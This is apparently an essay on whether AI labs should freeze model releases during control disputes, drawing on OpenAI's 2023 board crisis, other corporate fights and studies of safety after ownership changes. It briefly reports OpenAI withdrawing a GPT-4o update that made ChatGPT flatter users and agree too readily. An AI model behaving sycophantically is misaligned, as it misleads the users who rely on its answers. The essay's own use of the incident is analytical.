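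OpenAI delayed one launch, the GPT Store. At its developer conference on November 6, it had announced that users could build custom versions of ChatGPT, and it planned to open a store for them later that month. After Altman's return, it told the people building them that the store would open in early 2024 instead. Bloomberg attributed the delay to Altman's removal and reinstatement, while OpenAI wrote in its email that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!" The crisis probably caused the delay by taking up people's time. OpenAI does not seem to have decided that the store should wait until somebody had clear authority to approve it.

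### Release approval was already in dispute

A leadership crisis can only weaken release checks that were working beforehand, and testimony from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's were. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. The incident was one of the warning signs that led the board to remove Altman.

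McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. She and her colleagues had little confidence that they could make informed decisions with the information they received. The board had the power to stop the company's work, but it could hardly stop a launch it didn't know about.

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). According to AI Directory, she checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, found that his account did not match Altman's, and had the model reviewed anyway. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

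Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness for Musk, the law professor David Schizer, based his opinion on the assumption that Molo could prove this. Murati's account is better evidence because she was there, unlike Schizer. It is also less damning, because in her account the review took place. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whose account was right.

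All of this happened while everyone agreed that Altman was chief executive. The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo apparently depended on one executive checking what another had told her, and the board was badly informed about launches in general. Undisputed authority did not guarantee careful checking, so the dispute over who was in charge in November cannot fully explain whatever went unchecked that week.

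### Microsoft could have carried on

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and ran its models for its own customers, learned of the removal about a minute before the public did. That same day, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had a long-term agreement "with full access to everything we need" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

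He was blunter on Monday, when he said in On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". He described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". If OpenAI disappeared the next day, he said, Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to keep serving the existing products and continue the two companies' joint development work.

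Musk's lawyers later put that last remark to Nadella as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. He replied that he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, and had wanted customers to know they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

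Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology matter more for a freeze than control does. If Shear had frozen all of OpenAI's releases on Monday morning, Microsoft could have kept serving its own customers and launched new products with the same technology, provided Nadella described the contract correctly. The gap that Microsoft's current licence might leave in a freeze at OpenAI already existed in 2023.

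Nadella had good reason to sound confident that week, because he had to calm customers and protect Microsoft's share price, and nobody tested the contract. The deployment of GPT-4 in India is better evidence than his interview, because Microsoft put the model into use there before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it.

The staff could also have moved. By November 18, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing papers for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI, according to trial documents described by California Insider. If the employees had carried out their threat to leave, a freeze would have applied to a company with almost no staff, while the same people continued their work under Microsoft's licence.

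Nobody doubted who ran Microsoft, so a release by Microsoft would have had the clear decision-maker that a freeze is supposed to secure. But Microsoft was backing Altman against the board, and a launch that showed it could manage without OpenAI would have strengthened his side. OpenAI's directors were in no position to ask Microsoft to respect a freeze that weekend, and Nadella said he knew only one of them.

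### Did continuity work, or was nobody checking?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI coped. It gave free users the voice feature, a release it had already planned and that subscribers had used for two months, postponed the store, and repaired the outage within an afternoon. AIPressRoom's *Read Microsoft's internal memo about the chaos at OpenAI* reprinted a memo, written after Altman's return, in which Microsoft's leadership praised OpenAI for having "continued to ship product" and cited voice as the example. A freeze would have achieved very little. Free users would have got voice about a day late if the freeze had ended with Tuesday night's deal, or eight days late if it had lasted until Altman's formal reinstatement, still without any new review of the feature.

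On the less favourable reading, the week went well because nothing difficult came up. Shear was new to the company, the board had lost the confidence of the staff, and the senior executives were busy negotiating. It is hard to say who would have noticed a problem with a release and been able to enforce an order to stop it. No public account of those five days describes the Deployment Safety Board meeting, or anyone reconsidering a release because the chief executive had changed.

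That silence is weak evidence, because a company wouldn't normally announce an internal review of a voice feature, and this review may not have needed the chief executive's attention. The favourable reading is probably right about voice, but it doesn't extend to a new frontier model, where somebody has to judge new test results and accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's staff could keep an existing service running without a leader they recognised, but they didn't have to make that kind of judgment during those five days.

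The dispute was also too short to show what happens when one lasts for months, planned releases run out and new ones need approval. The engineers didn't get opposite instructions from two people about a launch, either. Either situation would put far more strain on a company than OpenAI faced over the voice release.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at the November 6 conference, eleven days before the board removed Altman. The company would have faced a harder test if the conference had been two weeks later, because the launch would have fallen on Shear's first day. Murati and Altman had disagreed over whether the model needed a safety review. With Altman gone, Shear would have had to ask Murati whether the review had taken place, on the same day she signed a letter calling for the resignation of the board that had appointed him.

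## Did companies keep releasing products through other control fights?

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 lasted five days, and nobody claimed to be chief executive in place of the person the board chose. Other companies have had longer and messier disputes. In the six cases below, the companies usually kept releasing products. The exception was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that split into two parts that needed each other to make products.

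| Case | What was in question | How long it lasted | Who ran daily operations | What the company released or held back | Harm that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022 | Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase, which he later tried to abandon | Six months | Parag Agrawal, the chief executive | Locked product changes briefly in April and again on closing day; launched an edit button in between | None known from the locks |
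| Stability AI, 2024 | Who would succeed a founder who had resigned | Three months | Two interim co-chief executives | Stable Diffusion 3, first hosted and then with open weights | Complaints about image quality and the licence |
| OpenAI, 2024–26 | Musk's lawsuit over its structure, and his $97.4 billion bid | Four days for the bid; 21 months from the federal filing to the verdict, with an appeal announced | Sam Altman, the chief executive | Several frontier models and two with open weights | None traceable to the dispute |
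| Arm China, 2020–22 | Whether the board had validly dismissed the chief executive | Nearly two years | Allen Wu, the dismissed executive | Kept licensing chip designs and launched its own | Its part-owner Arm lost effective oversight |
| Nexperia, since 2025 | Who could run the company and vote its shares | 14 months so far | Interim managers in the Netherlands, local managers in China | Stopped supplying silicon wafers directly to its main packaging plant | Chip shortages at carmakers, heavy losses at its owner |
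| Nvidia, 2026 | Who would succeed a chief executive who had resigned | 11 days | Colette Kress, the interim chief executive | A package of AI tools for scientists | A fall in the share price |

These are chosen cases that drew heavy press coverage, so they can't show how often a dispute causes harm. A dispute that the parties settled privately would not have made the news. Of these companies, only OpenAI, Stability AI and Nvidia were releasing their own AI models. There is no public case of two people claiming to be chief executive of the same frontier developer.

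### Releases under a recognised leader

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman publicly rejected the offer the same day, and the board unanimously rejected it four days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point, on February 27, and the bid had no visible effect on the launch.

Musk's lawsuit went on much longer. He dropped his first suit, in California state court, and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 the jury rejected the suit because it was filed too late, and Musk announced an appeal. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the suit's value at $150 billion.

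Between Musk's federal filing and the verdict, OpenAI released its o3 reasoning model, GPT-5 and, in August 2025, two open-weight models called gpt-oss. If Musk had won, a court might have changed who controlled OpenAI, but nobody could have recalled the gpt-oss weights. Even so, Altman and the board had clear authority to release them.

OpenAI did make a bad release in that period. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI attributed the problem to its training methods and gaps in its tests. There is little reason to blame the lawsuit, so a list of releases made during a dispute could easily mislead someone looking for a connection.

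Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use and also publishes open-weight models. Its board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, its chief executive for 33 years, on November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The company gave no reason. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) cited mounting pressure over extramarital affairs. The next day, Nvidia named Kress, its finance chief since 2013, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones as its first board chair. Jones expected the product roadmap "to continue without interruption".

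Four days later Nvidia introduced Nemotron for Science, which combined an open model with a new chemistry dataset and instructions for training the model further. The package was free, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). Lila Sciences, a biotech company and early user, had trained the model to design recipes for quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). The trained model reached 61% accuracy, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The open model seems to have come out in October, when Dotson (2026) reported on new additions to the Nemotron range in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. The November package therefore added data and methods to a model that people could probably already download. But Nvidia can't recall data and methods either, and it isn't public whether Kress approved the package or Huang did before he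 left.

Huang returned on November 23. Nvidia reported that the board had voted unanimously and that directors were satisfied with his candour. They had also taken advice from senior US government officials on whether his return posed a national security risk. About a week later, Nvidia announced more open models, for uses from finance to healthcare.

Shareholders bore the visible cost of the gap. The stock opened 12% or 14% lower on the day of the announcement (news outlets differ) and was down about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). It rose sharply after the reinstatement, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).

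Nobody challenged Kress's appointment, so a freeze triggered by rival claims to an office would never have started. A freeze triggered by any sudden vacancy would have held the science package back for a week. That freeze would also have needed a clear end date, because when the board reinstated Huang, it was still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and it promised to finish the inquiry. If the rule required the underlying matter to be resolved first, Nvidia's releases would have stayed frozen after Huang returned to work.

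Stability AI, best known for its Stable Diffusion text-to-image models, comes closer to the situation that worries supporters of a freeze, because it published a new model's weights under interim leaders. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024 after months of tension with investors. Chief operating officer Shan Shan Wong and chief technology officer Christian Laforte took over jointly.

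Stability had previewed Stable Diffusion 3 in February, while Mostaque was still in charge. The interim leaders offered it to developers as a hosted model in April and published the weights of a smaller version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on June 12. The company named a permanent chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, about two weeks later.

After the June release, users posted pictures the model had generated of people with mangled limbs, and Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because its licence was unclear. In July Stability admitted that the model had fallen short of expectations and issued a new licence, but it couldn't take back the weights it had already released.

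There is little evidence that the interim leadership was to blame for the quality of the release. Stability was also short of money and had lost several of the researchers behind its earlier models, and either problem could have hurt the release even under a permanent chief executive. Waiting two weeks would have left the decision to Akkaraju, who might well have released the model too, since the company had already promised the weights and its users were impatient for them.

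Mostaque's departure could have turned into a control dispute. He wrote on X that his shares still carried a majority of the votes and full control of the board. If that was right, he could have tried to replace the directors and reverse the interim leaders' plans. He didn't, so everybody accepted the two interim leaders' authority, though it depended on him not intervening.

### How Twitter locked its own product

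Twitter is the only one of the six known to have stopped changes to its own product because of a pending sale. On Monday, April 25, 2022, its board accepted Musk's offer. Neowin's *Twitter puts temporary ban on product changes to prevent sabotage*, citing Bloomberg, described a ban on product changes until at least that Friday. Staff could still make a change if it was critical to the business and a vice president had approved it.

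Twitter's management was worried about its employees, some of whom strongly opposed the sale. Government Technology also described tight limits on access to the source code, meant to prevent anyone from "going rogue". It was clear who was in charge, because Agrawal was chief executive before the deal and stayed in the job until it closed.

The chief executive continued to use his authority after the lock. Within three weeks he had dismissed Kayvon Beykpour, the head of product, and Bruce Falck, who ran the revenue side (Taylor, 2022, *‘This isn’t how I imagined leaving’*). Jay Sullivan temporarily took over both departments, and the company froze hiring. The people approving product changes could therefore differ from one month to the next, even under the same chief executive.

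In July Musk announced he was abandoning the purchase. Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete it, and in October, shortly before the trial, he agreed to go ahead. Twitter kept developing its product throughout the dispute, and in early October it started giving paying users in some countries an edit button, which users had requested for years.

The second lock came on October 27, the day the deal closed. Bloomberg's *Tesla Engineers Visit Twitter Office to Review Code for Musk* (2022) reported that Twitter engineers could not change the code after noon San Francisco time, to keep the product the same until the new owner took over. Engineers from Tesla, Musk's car company, were already at Twitter's headquarters that day to review the code for him.

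Musk's dispute with Twitter ran for six months, and the two known locks covered only a few days of it. They caused little disruption because they were short and, at least in April, urgent work could continue. Nobody can tell whether they prevented any sabotage. Twitter was protecting a live social network from tampering, while a freeze at an AI company would mainly delay a model the public didn't have yet.

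Twitter's most damaging release of that year came after the dispute was over. In November, the company started selling the blue check mark, which had previously identified accounts whose owners Twitter had verified. Impostors bought check marks and posed as well-known companies, including the drugmaker Eli Lilly, and Twitter suspended the sales within days. A freeze lasting until the deal closed would have ended about two weeks before that launch.

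### Who holds the seal, the factory and the bank account

In June 2020, Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he rejected the decision and kept running the company. Arm China licenses the British firm Arm's chip designs to customers in China. Arm, then owned by SoftBank of Japan, held just under half of Arm China's shares, and a group of mostly Chinese investors held the rest.

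Wu could do this because he had the company seal, a stamp that makes a Chinese company's documents binding. He was also the company's registered legal representative, the person with power to sign on its behalf. Replacing a legal representative normally requires papers stamped with the seal, so the board had trouble completing the dismissal without Wu's cooperation.

Arm China kept licensing Arm's designs to customers during the dispute, and in August 2021 it launched a brand for processors it had developed itself. It accounted for about 18% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2022, according to the prospectus for Arm's 2023 stock-market listing. But the dispute damaged oversight, leaving Arm reliant for a large part of its income on a business whose leader its own representatives had voted out. It also complicated SoftBank's plans to sell or list Arm. The dispute ended only in the spring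 of 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative and the leaders chosen by the board took over.

The company kept releasing products, apparently because Wu stayed in practical control during the almost two years his legal position was in doubt. A board order to freeze releases would have achieved very little, because Wu would have been the person carrying it out.

The dispute at Nexperia did much more damage because each side controlled part of the production process. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its European factories produce wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, and its plant in Dongguan, China, cuts up many of the wafers and packages the chips. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control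 Dispute*. Wingtech, a Chinese company, owned all of Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

Nexperia had gone through months of internal conflict, according to court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). American officials had warned the Dutch government that the company might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister issued an order that froze Nexperia's assets, staff and intellectual property for a year, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia China Vows Stability as Dutch Freeze Sparks Global Supply Concerns* (2025). The order also let the ministry block or reverse Nexperia's decisions (Calatayud and Kirby, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, 2025).

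A week later, in a separate case that several company officials had brought, a court suspended Zhang as a director. The court acted on its own assessment, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court also appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer vote its shares.

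The ministerial order was supposed to protect production, and in October Nexperia said it was "positive that day-to-day operations can continue". But China had restricted exports from the company's Chinese plant on October 4, and carmakers were soon scrambling for chips, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia's Dutch managers and its Chinese unit then fell out.

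In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the Dutch side accused the Chinese unit of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating company seals, and telling customers to send money to unauthorised bank accounts. The Dutch managers stopped supplying wafers directly to the Dongguan plant in late October. They could no longer see what happened inside the plant, and Nexperia warned that it could not guarantee the quality or authenticity of anything the plant had delivered since October 13. *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (Cheng, 2025) reported that the Chinese unit blamed the Dutch headquarters for suddenly halting supplies and promised customers stable production from other wafers.

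By early November, Nexperia was declaring force majeure, a formal notice that events outside its control might keep it from meeting its contracts. The Standard reported that the company didn't know whether or when its Chinese unit would send chips (*Nexperia unsure if and when China unit will send chips*). On November 27, the Dutch managers published an open letter to their Chinese subsidiaries because the subsidiaries hadn't responded to repeated attempts to reach them (Vimal, 2025).

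By then, China had eased its export restrictions, and the Dutch minister had suspended the order on November 19. The split continued anyway because the court's measures remained in force and the Chinese managers still ran the Dongguan plant. In February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* said the production chain was severely disrupted and deliveries were in serious danger. Sterling and Meijer reported that shortages were still affecting carmakers that month.

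The two parts of the company have since become less dependent on each other. Nexperia's Chinese unit found other wafer suppliers and had restarted work in Dongguan by September 2026. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. It is also suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain, a claim Wingtech rejects, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech lost 623 million yuan ($93 million) in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue fell by 93%, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported.

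Courts in China and the Netherlands have issued orders favoring opposite sides. In August, a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request, though Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. On November 11, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

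The leadership dispute was not the only cause of the shortages. American export rules and China's restrictions would have hurt Nexperia even if everyone had accepted its chief executive. But the disruption lasted well after China eased its restrictions, so the split inside the company probably caused much of the later damage.

In a fight over an AI company, the close equivalents of wafers and stamps would be the passwords to its cloud accounts, the system that releases new models to customers, and the stored weights. A group of engineers holding all three could keep releasing models whatever a court decided about the chief executive, much as Wu did. If rival groups each had a copy of the weights, one could offer the model without the other's safeguards. The other could then do little more than warn customers that it couldn't vouch for the product, as Nexperia did.

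### How long each freeze would have lasted

A freeze lasting from the start of each dispute to its resolution would have taken 11 days at Nvidia, three months at Stability AI and six months at Twitter. At Nexperia it would have passed 14 months, with no sign of a resolution. It would have lasted 21 months at OpenAI, not counting Musk's appeal, and nearly two years at Arm China. A rule designed around OpenAI's five-day leadership dispute could easily have stopped a company's releases for longer than a generation of models stays current.

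A freeze limited to rival claims over who runs a company would not have applied to most of these companies. OpenAI, Twitter, Stability AI and Nvidia each had a chief executive or interim leaders whom everyone recognised, so their releases would have gone ahead. The freeze would have applied to Arm China from the day Wu refused to leave, and arguably to Nexperia once its Chinese managers stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands.

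The narrower trigger therefore covers the cases where a freeze is best justified, but these disputes are also among the longest, and the hardest in which to enforce anything. Wu had no reason to obey a board he didn't recognise. Nexperia's Dutch managers had a court's backing from the first week of October 2025, but seven weeks later they wrote an open letter to their own factory.

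## Is a release riskier when leadership is contested?

No AI company is known to have released a dangerous model because of a dispute over who ran it. But there have been too few well-known disputes to rule out a moderate increase in risk. Better evidence might come from studying how a dispute would affect the launch decision, and from industries where enough companies have changed hands for researchers to measure the harm.

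A board vote doesn't change a model's weights. If the Tuesday launch in the earlier example is riskier after Friday's removal, the added risk must come from the people who judge the test results, choose the launch date or respond when something goes wrong.

### Four ways a dispute could do damage

The people who approve a release may have jobs that depend on who wins the dispute. OpenAI's chief executive picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group, so a member who recommends a delay could lose the seat if the claimant who wanted the launch wins. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could face similar pressure. An interim chief executive who hopes for the permanent job has a more direct interest, and might approve a model whose safety is in doubt to impress the directors.

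But approvers also have personal stakes when leadership is settled. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes University of Notre Dame research on the stock options that boards use to encourage chief executives to take risks. It found that these options may lead to more product safety problems, with no leadership dispute involved. A dispute could even make an approver more careful, because whoever wins might blame the approver for a bad launch. The pressure to approve is probably greatest when everyone can guess who will win and knows what the winner wants.

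A claimant may also launch a model to win over employees or investors. Praise comes on launch day, while any harm may take weeks to appear, and the dispute could be over by then. OpenAI's voice release in November 2023 partly fit this pattern. A claimant who expects to lose has even less reason to worry about later harm, because someone else will have to deal with it.

However, AI companies already hurry launches to keep up with competitors, and a launch that goes wrong within days would hurt the claimant who ordered it. Holding a model back can win support too, especially from employees who worry about safety. Frontier models also take time to prepare, so a faction can only rush out one that is nearly ready. If the company set the launch date before the dispute and nobody has changed it, there is little reason to suspect the motive. A claimant who brings the date forward, or drops a safeguard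 to meet it, deserves much more suspicion.

A dispute can also drive away safety staff or leave tests unfinished. If OpenAI had been testing a new model in November 2023 and its employees had carried out their threat to leave, Emmett Shear, the interim CEO, would have had incomplete results and almost nobody to explain them.

Tests completed before a leadership dispute remain valid if the model and its safeguards stay the same. If the testers finished on Thursday and the engineers launch the same weights with the same safeguards on Tuesday, the results still describe the model that customers receive. This is a strong argument that the dispute doesn't make a release riskier, and it covers many planned launches. It doesn't apply if someone trains the model further or loosens a filter after the tests. It also doesn't apply if the safeguards depend on people who have left. A company may have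 tested a model on the assumption that staff would watch for misuse and respond to alerts, and without those staff, customers get the same model with weaker protection.

Other industries give some reason to worry about staffing. Researchers studied aviation and railways in the United States and nuclear power in the United Kingdom after deregulation, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, and the long-term safety records of airlines and railways improved. But they warned that changes in management, staff numbers and company structure could damage safety culture, and that the speed of change could itself create hazards.

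The remaining danger comes after the launch, when there may be nobody with the authority to order a rollback. Suppose users find a way to get dangerous instructions from the new model. One claimant wants to withdraw it. The other, who approved the launch, argues that a better filter would be enough, perhaps because withdrawing the model would look like admitting failure.

Engineers can often act without the chief executive, as OpenAI's did during the November 2023 outage. But everyone agrees that a broken login system needs fixing. Withdrawing a paid product because of early, ambiguous signs of harm is harder, and an engineer with conflicting instructions might reasonably wait. This danger is the most closely tied to disputed authority, because the other three can arise under an undisputed chief executive. It doesn't apply to open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

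### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can only act on a safety problem if someone reports it. In October 2026, three employees OpenAI had dismissed warned that the company had made its staff afraid to report safety problems. Their dismissal shows how conflict inside a lab might affect people who raise concerns. It is only indirect evidence of what a leadership dispute would do, because nobody was disputing control of OpenAI at the time.

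OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of that month. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

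OpenAI said in an October 9 statement that "after a thorough investigation" it had concluded that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not publish details of any violation.

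The researchers' accounts are more specific. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

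In a joint four-page letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had left current employees "afraid to speak", and that they feared OpenAI might use the dismissal to justify limiting outside auditors' access.

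Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. Either way, a tester who sees colleagues escorted out for reasons the company won't publish may become more cautious about contacting an outside evaluator. But the claim that testers have become more cautious comes from three people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

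Some events from the same period count against the most pessimistic reading. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the dismissals became public, so it was still heeding someone's warnings. The fear about METR has also not come true so far, since OpenAI included METR among the outside assessors it brought in that November.

In a leadership dispute, an employee who reported a problem with a planned launch could seem to be taking sides. The claimant who wanted the launch might hold the report against the employee after winning, though the rival claimant would have a strong reason to listen and to protect the employee. OpenAI's staff openly opposed the board in November 2023, but they did so alongside hundreds of colleagues. A tester who reported an unwelcome result alone would be much more exposed to retaliation.

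### What happened when hospitals and reactors changed owners

Researchers have measured safety before and after changes of ownership in several industries. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) studied hospitals bought by private equity firms, which typically buy a business with borrowed money and sell it within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied nursing homes bought by such firms, and *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied injuries to employees after similar purchases. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied American nuclear reactors that regulated utilities had sold to independent power producers.

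All of them used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much safety changed at the sites that were sold, then subtracted the change over the same period at similar sites that kept their owners. This removes trends that affected both groups, such as a national fall in infections.

| Study | Sites that changed owner | Comparison group | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | 51 hospitals, with 662,095 stays by Medicare patients | 259 similar hospitals, with about 4.2 million stays | 25.4% more hospital-acquired conditions |
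| Gupta and colleagues | 1,674 nursing homes, bought in 128 deals | Other for-profit homes, from about 12,400 in total | 11% more deaths in the main estimate, 2% in a simpler one |
| Cohn and colleagues | 13,452 workplaces of 244 stock-market companies | Workplaces of similar size in the same industry | 11.1% to 15.0% fewer injuries per employee |
| Hausman | About half of US commercial reactors | Reactors that stayed with regulated utilities | Fewer unsafe events, with imprecise estimates |

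Hospital-acquired conditions are harms, such as falls and infections, that a patient did not have on arrival. Kannan and colleagues found a rise of 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), on top of about 18. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 37.7%, even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals had also been admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. Kannan and colleagues suspect that staff cuts explain part of the rise in harm. They caution that private equity firms don't choose hospitals at random, so the results don't prove that the purchases caused the rise.

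Gupta and colleagues found that nursing homes took in healthier patients after a purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would understate the harm. That comparison still showed a rise of 0.3 percentage points in deaths during the stay or the following 90 days, about 2% of the average rate. To correct for the change in patients, the researchers used people's tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live, since distance should have little to do with how ill a patient is. With this correction, the increase was 11%. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, also spent 3% fewer hours per patient.

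The effect of private equity ownership varies, even within healthcare. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no clinically meaningful change in how many patients went to hospital, and a modest fall in emergency visits, after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

Workplace injuries fell after the buyouts that Cohn and colleagues studied. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the drop was probably not just underreporting. Executives told the researchers that their new owners monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell less at companies that replaced the chief executive. Changing leaders might disrupt safety work, or buyers may be more likely to replace the chief executive at a badly run company,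 where improvement would be slow anyway.

Hausman found that safety at the nuclear plants improved after the sales while the reactors produced more electricity. Fires, serious enforcement actions and employees' exposure to radiation all fell. In an article about the research, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners had a strong financial reason to avoid accidents, because a reactor that shuts down stops earning money. She thought this incentive depended on a strict regulator that could close an unsafe plant. She also thought an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

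The nuclear result is weaker than it first appears. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors of method and data. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai found no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, so even if their criticisms are right, the evidence still counts against the idea that new owners generally bring more danger.

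### New chief executives and recalls

In a study of 125 American companies from 1992 to 2016, a company was most likely to recall a product just after a new chief executive took over (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022, *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*). The study covered 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls. The recall rate was 77% higher during roughly the first three years than later, according to Indiana University's announcement of the research, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021).

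Mayo and colleagues argue that recalls rise under a new chief executive because the newcomer can blame the predecessor for a faulty product and therefore has less to lose from recalling it. This is a better explanation than the idea that new leaders make products more dangerous, and it fits the finding that the rise was larger when the company had forced the predecessor out. Later in a chief executive's tenure, recalls fell most where the company had more discretion over whether to announce them, so some faults may have gone unannounced. The researchers had no data on whether executives did any of this consciously.

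Causation may also run the other way. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* reports that companies are more likely to replace their chief executive after a recall. A company with a run of faulty products might therefore have both more recalls and more new leaders, even if the changes in leadership did not make its products worse.

The research suggests that an interim chief executive of an AI company would find it fairly easy to withdraw a model their predecessor had launched, but harder to withdraw one they had approved themselves in their first week, because they would have nobody else to blame. In a contested removal, the person who approved the launch might be fighting to get the job back, and would have a strong reason to insist that nothing was wrong with the model.

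### How much riskier could a launch be?

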